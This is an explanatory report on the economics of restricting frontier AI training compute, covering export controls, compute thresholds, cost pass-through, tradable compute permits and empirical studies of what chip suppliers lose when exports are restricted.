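# Who Pays for Restricting Access to Frontier AI Training Compute

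## Compute restrictions and the costs they create

Compute restrictions are rules that limit who may obtain or use the computing power ("compute") behind the strongest AI models, or on what conditions. Compute refers to both the specialised chips and the number of calculations they carry out. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and the European Union attaches duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Researchers have proposed going further, up to requiring government permission for individual training runs. The restrictions are usually meant to protect national security and safety by keeping advanced AI from hostile armed forces and letting governments examine models that could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack.

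All of these rules cost money. Chip makers lose customers, data centres hire compliance lawyers, and governments pay inspectors. Users also wait longer for better models. These burdens often fall on people the law does not name.

### What frontier training needs

Training is the stage at which an AI model learns. The developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and changes those numbers a little at a time until the network's predictions improve. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, a chip's operations per second would be the car's speed.

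More training compute has reliably produced better models, so developers keep buying it. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has improved much more slowly, by about 49 percent a year since 2023. Developers have made up most of the difference by spending more, and training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year.

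A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, for about 8,000 years, or 30,000 of them for a little over three months. This estimate assumes that each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and that a training run gets perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. The chips have to be close together, with fast links between them and a very large power supply. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and national AI capability, puts a cluster of 100,000 chips at three to five billion dollars of capital and 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity.

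Few companies can make these chips. Many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Factories take years to build, so supply responds slowly when demand rises.

Governments restrict chips rather than software or ideas partly because chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can easily copy a trained model or an algorithm while the original owner still has it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the standard work on the subject, lists four properties that make compute governable: large clusters are hard to hide, a seller can withhold a chip from a particular buyer, anyone can count chips and operations, and the supply chain depends on a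 few firms.

Frontier compute is compute on the scale that the most capable models of the day require. Lawmakers usually set the threshold at 10^26 operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers can estimate training compute before they build a model, and that outsiders who run the data centres may be able to check it. But any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Developers train larger models each year, so the threshold covers more of them; Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a model from 2025, took about 5×10^26 operations. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

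That drift is already visible. On 5 December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, relayed a statement by the AI company Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, and often considerably less. Anthropic's largest models may still exceed that threshold. Even so, a duty that starts at 10^26 would miss some models at or near the frontier, and a lower threshold would impose costs on smaller firms.

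### The restrictions in December 2026

Export licensing requirements are law and are the most developed of these rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, requires a licence for advanced AI chips that go to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May that exporters must keep applying for these licences. The US has both tightened and loosened the terms. Since 15 January 2026, officials have reviewed exports of certain chips from the United States to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case; previously, they presumed refusal. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* that the exporter must, among other things, check its customers, have a third party in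 the United States test the chips, and certify that American buyers have enough supply.

The law also limits remote access, meaning the use of chips in someone else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, extends licensing to overseas data centres that serve such companies on a large scale. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

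The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered models above the same threshold whose training compute cost more than $100 million. Several states have since passed frontier AI laws, and bills are pending in Congress.

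Export rules already require third-party tests and customer checks, but most verification and security conditions are still proposals. Belfield proposes a registry of advanced chips, random audits, usage reports from the largest data centres and stricter protection against theft of models. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms that might support such a system and found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Threshold duties are therefore cheaper today than they would be if those figures were independently verified. One of the more ambitious mechanisms, an on-chip meter that counts operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then about four more years to be in enough chips.

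No country yet limits the pace of training, but several limits have been proposed. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually approve frontier training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raise the possibility of a large government reserve of compute, which officials could release or hold back to speed up or slow down AI progress. Ansari also describes a proposed "Global Compute Pause Button", which would use chips that stop after a set number of operations.

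### Five costs

Economists distinguish between two things commonly called costs. A resource cost is labour, equipment or output that society loses. For example, an engineer who spends a month on licence applications cannot spend it designing chips. A transfer is money that moves from one party to another. When a company pays a tax, the treasury gains what the company loses, and nothing is wasted. Compute restrictions produce both, often in the same transaction.

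| Cost | Example | Resource cost or transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | A chip maker may not supply a Chinese cloud company | Mix: a rival may gain part of the profit, and the rest disappears |
| Dearer or scarcer compute | A developer pays more for each hour on a chip | Mix: the higher price is a transfer to chip owners; the work nobody does is a resource cost |
| Compliance and verification | Lawyers, audits, customer checks, tamper-evident hardware | Resource cost, apart from fees paid to the government |
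| The regulator's own budget | Licensing officers, inspectors, test equipment | Resource cost; the taxes or fees that fund it are transfers |
| AI services delayed or forgone | A hospital gets a better diagnostic model a year late | Almost entirely resource cost |

Suppose, with invented figures, that data centres rent out 100 million chip-hours a month at $2 an hour, which just covers their costs. A restriction cuts supply to 80 million hours and the price rises to $3. The extra dollar is a restriction premium, a cost that exists only because of the rule. Customers pay chip owners $80 million more a month for the hours that remain. This extra income is a transfer, which economists call a scarcity rent.

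The resource cost comes from the 20 million hours that customers no longer rent. The customers who dropped out valued those hours at between $2 and $3 each. If their valuations are spread evenly over that range, they lose an average of 50 cents an hour, or $10 million in total. This $10 million is the loss to society as a whole, and it is the figure to use when judging whether the rule is wasteful. Customers as a group are $90 million worse off, which is more useful for predicting who will complain about the rule.

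A chip maker that loses a $100 million order loses only the profit it cannot replace. It avoids the expense of making the chips or, while chips are scarce, may sell them to another buyer. If a foreign competitor fills the order, part of that profit moves abroad, which is a loss to the United States but a transfer within the world economy. Much of the dispute over export controls depends on whether people are counting losses to the United States or to the world as a whole.

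Proposals are most optimistic about the cost of compliance. Belfield expects it to be a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model, since only a few very rich companies train at that scale, and they do so once or twice a year. This argument relies on the size of the companies and applies better to paperwork than to hardware. Ansari reports one design for on-chip security that would occupy less than 1 percent of the area of an H100. Another design uses a separate processor to inspect everything that enters or leaves the chip, and nobody has yet published how much this would slow the chip down. A slowdown of a few percent across a cluster worth several billion dollars would cost far more than the legal fees for compliance.

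The loss from AI services that arrive late or never is the hardest of the five costs to measure, because there is no record of, for example, a medicine that researchers did not find. It could still be the largest of the five, and most of the people who bear it will never know.

Adding the five amounts together would overstate the total cost because they overlap. If a restriction makes chips more expensive, a cloud company may raise its rental prices, a developer may then raise its subscription price, and a user may cancel. An analyst who adds up the losses at each step would count much of the same loss several times.

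### The payers

Compute restrictions can make several groups poorer, including chip makers and their shareholders. AI developers can also lose money, and many of them own little of the hardware they depend on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Data centres can therefore pass the cost of a legal duty on to developers through the rent. The cloud and technology companies can lose money too, and Epoch AI estimates that five of them held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Taxpayers fund the regulator and any compensation, and users can face higher prices and longer waits.

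The last group is firms and states abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Domestic American rules on training therefore cover most of the world's compute, while export rules restrict buyers who already had much less.

A company on this list can often recover some or all of a charge from its customers. Economists call the share it recovers pass-through, and they say the incidence falls on whoever is poorer once all prices have settled.

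Who pays for a restriction is a separate question from whether it is worth having. A rule that prevents $10 billion of expected harm at a resource cost of $1 billion is worth having even if the wrong people pay, and the remedy is to change who pays. If the same rule prevented almost nothing, dividing the cost fairly would not make it worthwhile. The benefit of restricting compute is disputed. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that returns to ever larger training runs diminish, so limits on total compute may fail to keep frontier abilities out of many hands. In practice the two questions are connected, because the way a government collects the money changes behaviour. For example, a charge on each chip discourages purchases, while a grant from general taxation does not, and companies that pay heavily have more reason to evade a rule or lobby against it.

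Researchers on compute governance have written far more about whether restrictions can work than about who would pay for them. Ansari complains that policy authors invoke on-chip meters and remote off-switches without asking whether engineers can build them, or at what cost, and responds mainly with a four-point scale of technical readiness. *Beyond Training* (2026) offers a similar taxonomy of feasibility for the compute that models use after training. Sastry and colleagues warn of economic harm from badly designed rules, but the six risks they emphasise concern privacy, leaked secrets, concentrated power, technical progress, small but dangerous models, and evasion. Pistillo and colleagues come closest to explaining who pays. They favour thresholds partly because these spare small companies, universities and individual researchers, which shows which firms would bear the costs at first but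 not whether those firms would pass them on.

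## How a cost passes from the firm charged to its customers and suppliers

Lawmakers can choose which firm must pay a charge, but they rarely control the prices that firms set afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that data centres rent out chips at $2.00 an hour and a government then charges them $1.00 for every hour rented. If the rent rises to $2.70, customers bear 70 cents of the charge. The data centres keep $1.70 an hour after paying the charge, 30 cents less than before.

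Suppose the government charges the customers instead. They were willing to pay $2.70 in all, so they offer $1.70 in rent and pay the other dollar to the treasury. The data centres accept because they also kept $1.70 under the first arrangement, so everyone ends up in the same position as before.

*Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2013) traces this result to work by Fleeming Jenkin from 1871–72 and shows that it also holds for monopolies and for small groups of competing sellers. A government can therefore charge whoever is easiest to inspect, which for compute probably means a few large data centres rather than their many customers. But the result holds only if prices are free to change. If a developer has a three-year contract at a fixed rent, the data centre bears the whole charge until the contract ends, unless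 the contract lets it add new taxes to the bill.

### Elasticity and the competitive formula

How buyers and sellers split the dollar depends on how easily each can cut back. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 percent. If rents rise 10 percent and customers rent 5 percent fewer hours, the elasticity of demand is 0.5, ignoring the minus sign. The elasticity of supply is the same measure for sellers. Demand is inelastic when its elasticity is below 1, which means customers cut their use by a smaller percentage than the price rises.

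In a competitive market, where no single buyer or seller can move the price, the buyers' share of a small charge is

e_S / (e_S + e_D)

where e_S is the elasticity of supply and e_D the elasticity of demand. The derivation is short. If buyers bear a share s of the charge, they cut their purchases in proportion to e_D × s. Sellers bear the remaining 1 − s and cut their sales in proportion to e_S × (1 − s). Every hour that someone sells is an hour that someone buys, so the two cuts must be equal, and solving for s gives the formula.

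Customers bear more of a charge once suppliers have had time to adjust. Suppose the elasticity of demand for chip-hours is 0.5 (all elasticities here are invented). In the first months after a charge, data-centre owners have already bought their chips, and an idle chip earns nothing, so they supply almost as many hours as before. With a supply elasticity of 0.1, customers bear 17 percent of the charge and owners 83 percent. Over some years, owners can stop replacing worn-out chips. If the supply elasticity is then 4, customers bear 89 percent and owners 11 percent.

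A firm can also pass a cost back to its suppliers. A data centre that cannot raise its rents will offer less for its next batch of chips, and a chip maker with no better offer will have to accept the lower price. When chips are scarce, the chip maker can sell to others, so the data centre bears the cost itself.

### Monopoly and oligopoly

Monopolists pass on costs too. Suppose customers would rent 10 million hours a year if the hours were free, and 1 million fewer for each dollar added to the price, so nobody would rent at $10. If each hour costs the monopolist $2, its most profitable price is $6, halfway between $2 and $10. A charge of $1 an hour raises its cost to $3 and its most profitable price to $6.50. A monopolist passes on exactly half of such a charge whenever demand is linear, as it is here, and its cost per hour is constant.

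The monopolist in this example still loses about twice as much as its customers. Its profit falls from $16 million to $12.25 million and customers lose about $1.9 million, while the treasury collects only $3.5 million. Under competition, a small charge costs buyers and sellers together about as much as it raises. A monopolist already sells fewer hours than would be best for society, and the charge reduces sales further, so the combined loss is much larger than the revenue.

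The one-half figure also depends on the shape of demand. Weyl and Fabinger show that pass-through rises when a few customers value a product far more than the rest do. If willingness to pay were distributed like high incomes, a monopolist with constant costs would, by their estimates, raise its price by one and a half to three times the charge. They expect less pass-through for products that save every customer a similar amount of money. AI services include both kinds, so theory alone cannot determine the pass-through rate.

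The markets for frontier AI and AI chips are closer to oligopolies, in which a few sellers each take account of the others. Neither formula covers this case, so Weyl and Fabinger add a "conduct parameter" that runs from 0 under perfect competition to 1 under monopoly. In the simplest model of oligopoly, the Cournot model, identical firms choose how much to sell and the market sets the price. The parameter is then 1 divided by the number of firms. If demand is linear and unit costs are constant, the results for a small charge are as follows.

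| Number of sellers | Price rise per $1 of charge | Lost profit per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| 2 | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| 4 | $0.80 | $0.40 |
| Very many | $1.00 | $0 |

More competition shifts more of a charge from firms' profits to their customers, because firms in a competitive market have no spare profit to absorb it.

Real AI companies sell products that differ, and they set prices rather than quantities. In many models of such markets, higher prices weaken competition between sellers, which makes pass-through higher than the table suggests. A charge that applies to only some sellers tends to lower pass-through, because a firm that raises its price can lose customers to rivals that are not charged. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2021), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, corrected a different part of the theory, on what happens when extra supply enters a market from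 outside. Their correction would matter for estimating the effect of a government compute reserve, but it does not change the table.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how concentrated the market for models is, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. The largest model creator held between 25 and 50 percent of usage over the year, and the second largest held between 15 and 30 percent. Concentration was higher within particular uses. In programming, health and marketing, it was about as high as in a market with two or three equal firms, and in translation it was higher still.

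These positions did not last, however. The ten leading models in December 2025 had about 60 percent of usage, and none of them existed in February. A seller that expects a rival to release a new model within months may hesitate to raise its price, even if it has few competitors today. Demirer and colleagues stress that OpenRouter is only one part of the market, so shares on OpenRouter may differ from those across the industry.

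There are fewer sellers at the hardware end. Many steps in making an AI chip have at most three manufacturers, and five companies hold most of the world's AI compute. The competitive formula therefore fits poorly, but these figures are not enough to calculate a pass-through rate. A chip seller with a full order book may already charge as much as buyers will pay for a fixed number of chips. If so, it would have to absorb most of a new charge on its sales. This may apply to the 25 percent US charge on chips sold to China.

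A cost charged to the chip maker passes through several markets before it reaches users, and each market may absorb part of it. Suppose the chip maker passes on 67 percent of a charge, the cloud company 90 percent of what it receives, and the AI developer 80 percent. Users then pay 48 cents of each dollar charged. These rates are invented too, and the users' share is sensitive to them. If each firm passed on 95 percent, users would pay 86 cents.

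### Per-unit costs and fixed costs

All of this concerns costs that rise with every unit of compute, such as a charge on each chip-hour or a security device that slows each chip. These raise the cost of serving one more customer, so they usually affect prices soon. A fixed cost, such as an annual audit, stays the same however much the firm sells.

Suppose the monopolist that charges $6 and earns $16 million a year must now pay $3 million for an audit. If it keeps its price, it earns $13 million. If it raises the price to $6.50, it loses customers and earns $12.75 million. Six dollars is still the most profitable price, so in the short run the owners pay the full $3 million.

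In the long run, a fixed cost can reach customers by reducing the number of sellers. If the same invented market has four identical firms competing as in Cournot's model, the price is $3.60 and each firm earns $2.56 million, too little to cover a $3 million audit. If one firm leaves, the price rises 11 percent to $4.00, and the other three earn $4 million each, which leaves them $1 million after the audit. Small firms are the most likely to leave or never enter, which is the main argument for exempting developers below a revenue threshold.

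It is less clear how heavy such costs are in practice. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, cite an estimate that companies in the European Union spend up to $35,000 a year complying with the AI Act, which they consider a large barrier for start-ups. The sum looks modest for any company that can afford to train a sizeable model, but it leaves out certification and other requirements, which could cost more.

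A charge on training compute is a per-unit cost for a cloud company, because it applies to every hour that a developer rents, but for the developer it is part of the fixed cost of creating a model. Once the model is trained, the charge does not affect the cost of answering another question, so the developer has little immediate reason to raise its prices. It may instead train smaller models, release them less often or give up on a model that no longer looks profitable.

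A rule that covers only training could substantially lower the quality of future models and delay their release, while barely changing the price of today's models. A rule that makes all chips scarcer also raises the cost of answering each question, because the same chips are often used for both training and running models. It raises the cost of safety research that needs those chips too.

### How users respond to higher prices

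Demirer and colleagues provide the best available estimates of demand. Developers of "open" models publish the files needed to run them, so several companies can host the same model at different prices. The study compared usage across these hosts, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text by which sellers meter AI services. The preferred estimate of the price elasticity is 1.11, meaning that when one host raises its price by 10 percent, its usage falls by about 11 percent.

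Comparing the same model across hosts matters because better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Without a control for the model, the estimated price sensitivity is only 0.55.

The elasticity of 1.11 should not be used for a compute restriction, because it reflects customers' ability to move to another host with the identical model when their own host raises its price. If compute becomes more expensive for every host, customers may not find a cheaper one. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect demand in the whole market to be substantially less elastic in the short run, though they do not estimate by how much.

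Two studies with weaker methods support the same conclusion. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes demand as inelastic overall. It reports that businesses keep paying high prices for important tasks, while hobbyists move to cheaper models. In its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic found that business customers used its model Claude more for expensive kinds of task than for cheap ones. Computing and mathematical tasks, for example, cost over 50 percent more than sales tasks and were far more common. Anthropic concludes that cost plays little part in what businesses choose to automate. That seems too strong, because the expensive tasks may be the most valuable ones, and the comparison does not show what customers would do if the price of a given task rose.

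If demand is as inelastic as this suggests, users would bear most of any cost that raises the price of running models. Businesses would mostly keep using the same models and pay the higher price. Hobbyists and small projects would more often switch to weaker models, so they would get poorer service rather than a larger bill.

The price rise can be roughly estimated for open models. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) found that the prices hosts charged for two open models from 2024 appeared to be less than twice the cost of renting the chips, so chip rental made up at least half of the price. If rents rose 30 percent, from $2.00 to $2.60 an hour, and hosts passed on the full increase, users would pay 15 to 30 percent more. Full pass-through is plausible because more than 20 companies host some open models.

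The same comparison is a reason to be cautious about the figure of 1.11. If a host lost only 11 percent of its usage after a 10 percent price rise, the standard pricing formula implies it should charge about ten times its running costs. Hosts charge far less than that. The most likely explanation is that the estimate captures day-to-day reactions, and that a host that kept its prices high would lose many more customers over several months.

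Prices change less often for closed models, which only their creators and selected partners can offer. Weighted by usage, these prices changed in 0.9 percent of weekly observations, against 10.5 percent for open models, and developers often release a new version at the same price as the one before. They may respond to more expensive compute by tightening usage limits or charging more for the next model, and a price index would be slow to reflect either. Users may not switch to open models in large numbers. Demirer and colleagues report in the 2026 journal version of the study that open models cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones, yet closed models still had most of the usage on OpenRouter in late 2025.

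Falling prices make it harder to see what a restriction costs users. The price of using a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. A restriction could cost users a lot even if no price rises. For example, a bill might fall by 40 percent when it would otherwise have fallen by 60 percent.

None of these studies shows how people would respond to a large and lasting price increase. Demirer and colleagues draw no conclusion about the long run, because firms take time to decide how much to rely on AI. The data also cover software that calls finished models automatically, rather than consumer subscriptions. They do not measure how much less training compute developers would buy if it cost more, which is the elasticity that matters most for a restriction on training.

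### Who receives the scarcity rent

A government can also limit the quantity of compute directly and let the price adjust. In the same invented market, data centres rent out 100 million chip-hours a month at $2.00 each, which just covers their costs. This time a cap cuts the supply to 90 million hours, and the price rises to $2.60. The government enforces the cap with permits that firms may trade, each good for one chip-hour.

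An hour now sells for 60 cents more than it costs to supply, so a permit is worth 60 cents. The scarcity rent is 90 million times 60 cents, or $54 million a month. The resource cost of the 10 million lost hours, worked out as before, is $3 million. Who gets the $54 million depends on how the government hands out the permits.

| Monthly gain or loss | Free permits for existing data centres | Auction |
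|---|---|---|
| Customers | −$57 million | −$57 million |
| Data centres | +$54 million | $0 |
| Treasury | $0 | +$54 million |
| Society as a whole | −$3 million | −$3 million |

Customers pay $2.60 in both cases. A data centre that received its permits free has no reason to charge less, because it could sell each permit to another firm for 60 cents. Free permits therefore protect the owners of data centres but not their customers. If the government gave the permits to AI developers instead, the developers would receive the 60 cents per permit.

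The table assumes that data centres can avoid the cost of the hours they no longer supply. At first, many chips would stand idle, so the loss would be larger than $3 million. The table also assumes that bidders compete. If only a few large companies took part in an auction, they might hold their bids down and keep some of the rent.

When there are no permits, the rent goes to whoever already controls the scarce good. A limit on chip production, for example, could let chip makers charge more for every chip they sell. If those companies have foreign shareholders, part of the money leaves the country.

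Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable AI permits for a different purpose, which is to reduce emissions and help smaller companies. They would limit only the compute that companies use to run models, because they consider a cap on development too harsh. Companies would receive their permits free. Many leading carbon markets, including those of the EU, China, California and South Korea, also give out free permits, partly to discourage firms from moving to places with laxer rules. Bornstein and Bedi expect that AI companies would also move if they had to buy permits.

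There are two common ways to divide free permits. Grandfathering gives each firm a fraction of its past use. If a worldwide compute cap used grandfathering, the five companies with 71 percent of AI compute would receive about $38 million of the $54 million in the example, and new firms would have to buy permits from them. Benchmarking multiplies a firm's current output by a standard for efficient production. Bornstein and Bedi choose benchmarking so that efficient companies have permits left over to sell.

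In the paper's mathematical model, free permits make a company richer but do not change how much compute it uses, which depends on the running cost and the permit price. However, the model covers only one year. Under benchmarking, a company that uses more compute this year can receive more permits later, which gives it a reason to use more and would weaken the reduction the system is meant to achieve.

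*AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, makes a more ambitious proposal, presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its "Plan A", the United States and China delay AI far more capable than humans until 2040. Participating countries let their production of compute and robots grow no more than fourfold a year, and by 2032 a permit for one robot costs around $200,000, according to a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer thinks the real price would be higher.

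Plan A would auction the compute permits and pay the proceeds to the public as a dividend. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare this to a tax on capital. They expect a growing share of income to go to the owners of compute and robots as AI takes over human work, and argue that only policies that spread this income widely will reduce inequality for long. The comparison holds for an auction, but free permits under the same cap would make these owners richer.

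An auction within one country does not determine how many permits each country may issue, which the LessWrong reviewer expects to be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would shrink China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on what each country already has. At $200,000 a permit, the right to build a million more robots would be worth $200 billion to the country that gets it.

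## What sellers lose when exports are restricted: chips, satellites and Cold War computers

Banning a sale, unlike taxing it, raises no money for the government. The seller loses any profit it cannot replace, and the size of that loss depends partly on when the government imposes the ban.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip maker sells $1 billion in chips a year to Chinese customers and spends $600 million making them. If a ban arrives before production starts and no other buyers appear, the company loses $1 billion of revenue but only $400 million of profit. If it finds buyers for half the chips at the old price, it loses $200 million of profit. The loss is largest if the ban arrives after the chips are made and they suit no other buyer. The company has then spent $600 million with no revenue to cover it, which leaves it $1 billion worse off than if it had made the sale.

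As with the cost of an audit, the company usually cannot recover the loss by charging its remaining customers more, so shareholders pay first. Employees later bear part of the loss if the company cuts jobs, and future customers do if it cuts research and its next chips are worse or arrive later.

The main economic worry about export controls is their effect on research. Designing a chip is a fixed cost, and foreign sales help pay for the next design. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2019), a Washington think tank, adds that each foreign sale keeps revenue away from competitors abroad. *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes a worst case in which lower revenue leads to less research, weaker products and still lower revenue.

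### The New York Fed study

The best measurements of these losses come from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2025), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It examines what happens to American suppliers when the US government puts a Chinese customer on one of its export control lists. The most important of these lists is the Entity List. American companies need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on it, and officials usually refuse.

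Part of the work is an event study, which measures how share prices react to news. The researchers identified 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which a listing affected an American supplier. For each case, they estimated how the supplier's shares normally moved with the market, using data from 150 to 50 days before the announcement. They then predicted how the shares would have moved around the announcement without the news, and compared this prediction with the actual movement.

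Affected suppliers' shares fell 2.5 percent more than predicted in the 20 days after the announcement. Most of the fall came in the first few days, and there was no clear fall beforehand, which makes it more likely that the listing was the cause. The average affected supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the study puts the total loss for the 156 suppliers in its sample at $130 billion.

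The 2.5 percent fall is more reliable than the $130 billion total. A loss of $857 million at 2.5 percent implies an average company worth about $34 billion, so a few very large companies account for much of the total. The total is accurate only if those companies' shares fell by about the same percentage as the others'. It also covers 13 years of listings, many of them in telecommunications and transport. *Collateral Damage* attributes the 2.5 percent fall to the chip rules of October 2022, but that figure is an average over all the listings.

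Crosignani and colleagues also used company accounts to see whether investors were right to worry. They compared affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. Revenue at the affected companies fell 8.6 percent relative to the others, and employment fell 6.6 percent. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Banks reduced their term loans to these companies, charged them higher interest margins and sought earlier repayment. Capital spending did not fall significantly, which suggests the companies still expected good long-run opportunities.

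These estimates leave out the 17 of 156 cases in which a supplier's first listing was not the one that hurt its share price most. That tilts the sample a little towards companies with more to lose. The researchers report similar but less precise results when they include all the cases.

The suppliers lost more business than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and started 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. An American exporter can be liable if a customer passes controlled goods to a listed company, and an unlisted customer may be listed the next year. Chinese companies made up only 9.4 percent of the average affected supplier's customers, so an 8.6 percent fall in revenue suggests the lost customers were unusually large.

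Over the next three years, the suppliers gained no significant number of customers in the United States, the European Union or friendly Asian countries to replace those they had lost. The data cover the number of customers, not sales, so existing customers may have bought more. Revenue still fell, so any such purchases did not make up for the loss on average, but a company whose products are scarce could do much better than the average.

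The controls the US placed on exports to Russia in 2014 had similar side effects. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Basker and Kamal (2026) found that affected companies became less likely to export the restricted goods to Russia, as intended. But the companies also exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries, and had lower average payrolls. Basker and Kamal also found that the share of US exports under controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so more companies now face these risks.

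### Market value and annual cost

A company's market value reflects the profits investors expect it to earn in all future years, with distant profits counting for less, so the $130 billion fall is not an annual cost. If investors wanted a return of 7 percent a year, the fall would correspond to about $9 billion of lost profit a year if they expected the loss to continue forever, or about $32 billion a year if they expected it to last only five years. Share prices alone are not enough to tell which they expected.

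Investors can also be wrong. *Collateral Damage* reports that an index of the 30 largest American-listed chip companies fell 8 percent after the October 2022 rules and later recovered. The recovery may mean that investors had overestimated the harm, or that good news, such as the AI boom, outweighed a loss that remained.

The $130 billion also includes only what the suppliers' shareholders lost. It leaves out any gains to foreign competitors that made the sales instead and any tax the US Treasury lost on the suppliers' lower profits.

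### Research budgets

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, from November 2025, estimates what American chip companies would lose if they could sell nothing to China. ITIF presents this as a hypothetical case, since current controls are much narrower. China bought about $151 billion of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied just over half, or about $77 billion. In the model, these sales disappear in the first year. Research spending falls 24 percent, from $56.2 billion to about $43 billion, and the industry loses more than 80,000 of its 345,000 jobs.

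Most of these results follow from the assumptions. The $77 billion is 24 percent of the American industry's revenue. Because the model assumes that companies always spend 17.7 percent of revenue on research, research must also fall by 24 percent, and jobs fall in proportion for the same reason. The model doesn't include the possibility that companies find other buyers. ITIF considers the fixed research share cautious because it expects companies to cut research faster than their revenue falls. But a company may protect its research when sales fall, since a good team of chip designers is hard to rebuild.

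Some of ITIF's estimates are rough. It assumes that American companies have the same share of the Chinese market for every kind of chip, so it puts their losses in memory chips at $20.1 billion, although South Korean companies lead that market. It also multiplies the lost chip jobs by 5.7 to estimate that almost 500,000 jobs would disappear in other industries. Many of the people who lost those jobs would find other work, so this figure is a poor measure of the loss to society.

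ITIF receives some of its funding from technology companies, and it recommends keeping chip controls to a minimum. Many of its inputs come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers. ITIF explains its method, though, and the arithmetic is easy to check. The $77 billion is best treated as an upper limit on the sales a full ban could have cost at 2024 levels, not a forecast.

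However, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found that chip companies affected by the October 2022 rules raised their research spending by 68 percent, against 27 percent for unaffected companies. The study compared actual spending in the two years before and after the rules at the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which come from the United States and allied countries. It used the companies' statements to investors to decide which ones the controls had affected.

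CSIS does not conclude that controls help research. The 2022 rules applied to the chips and equipment behind the AI boom, so the companies they affected also had the fastest growth in other sales. Governments were also offering the industry large subsidies. CSIS adds that the companies kept their most innovative customers and suppliers, and their high profits would have protected research even if revenue had fallen.

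The study's earlier comparison is more informative because the AI boom distorts it less. In May 2019 the US government put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List. Over the next two years, affected and unaffected chip companies both raised research spending by about 30 percent. Patent filings rose 21 percent at the affected companies and 12 percent at the others. The sample is small, however, and CSIS chose companies that were in the index in September 2024, so it may leave out companies that shrank badly after 2019.

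| | Crosignani and colleagues | ITIF | CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Listings of Chinese organisations, 2010–2022 | Hypothetical loss of all chip sales to China | Huawei listing in 2019 and chip rules in 2022 |
| Sellers | American suppliers in many industries | The whole American chip industry | 30 leading chip companies |
| Method | Comparison with similar exporters | Calculation from 2024 sales | Comparison of research spending before and after |
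| Main result | Revenue 8.6% lower, jobs 6.6% lower | Research spending 24% lower | No visible harm to research |

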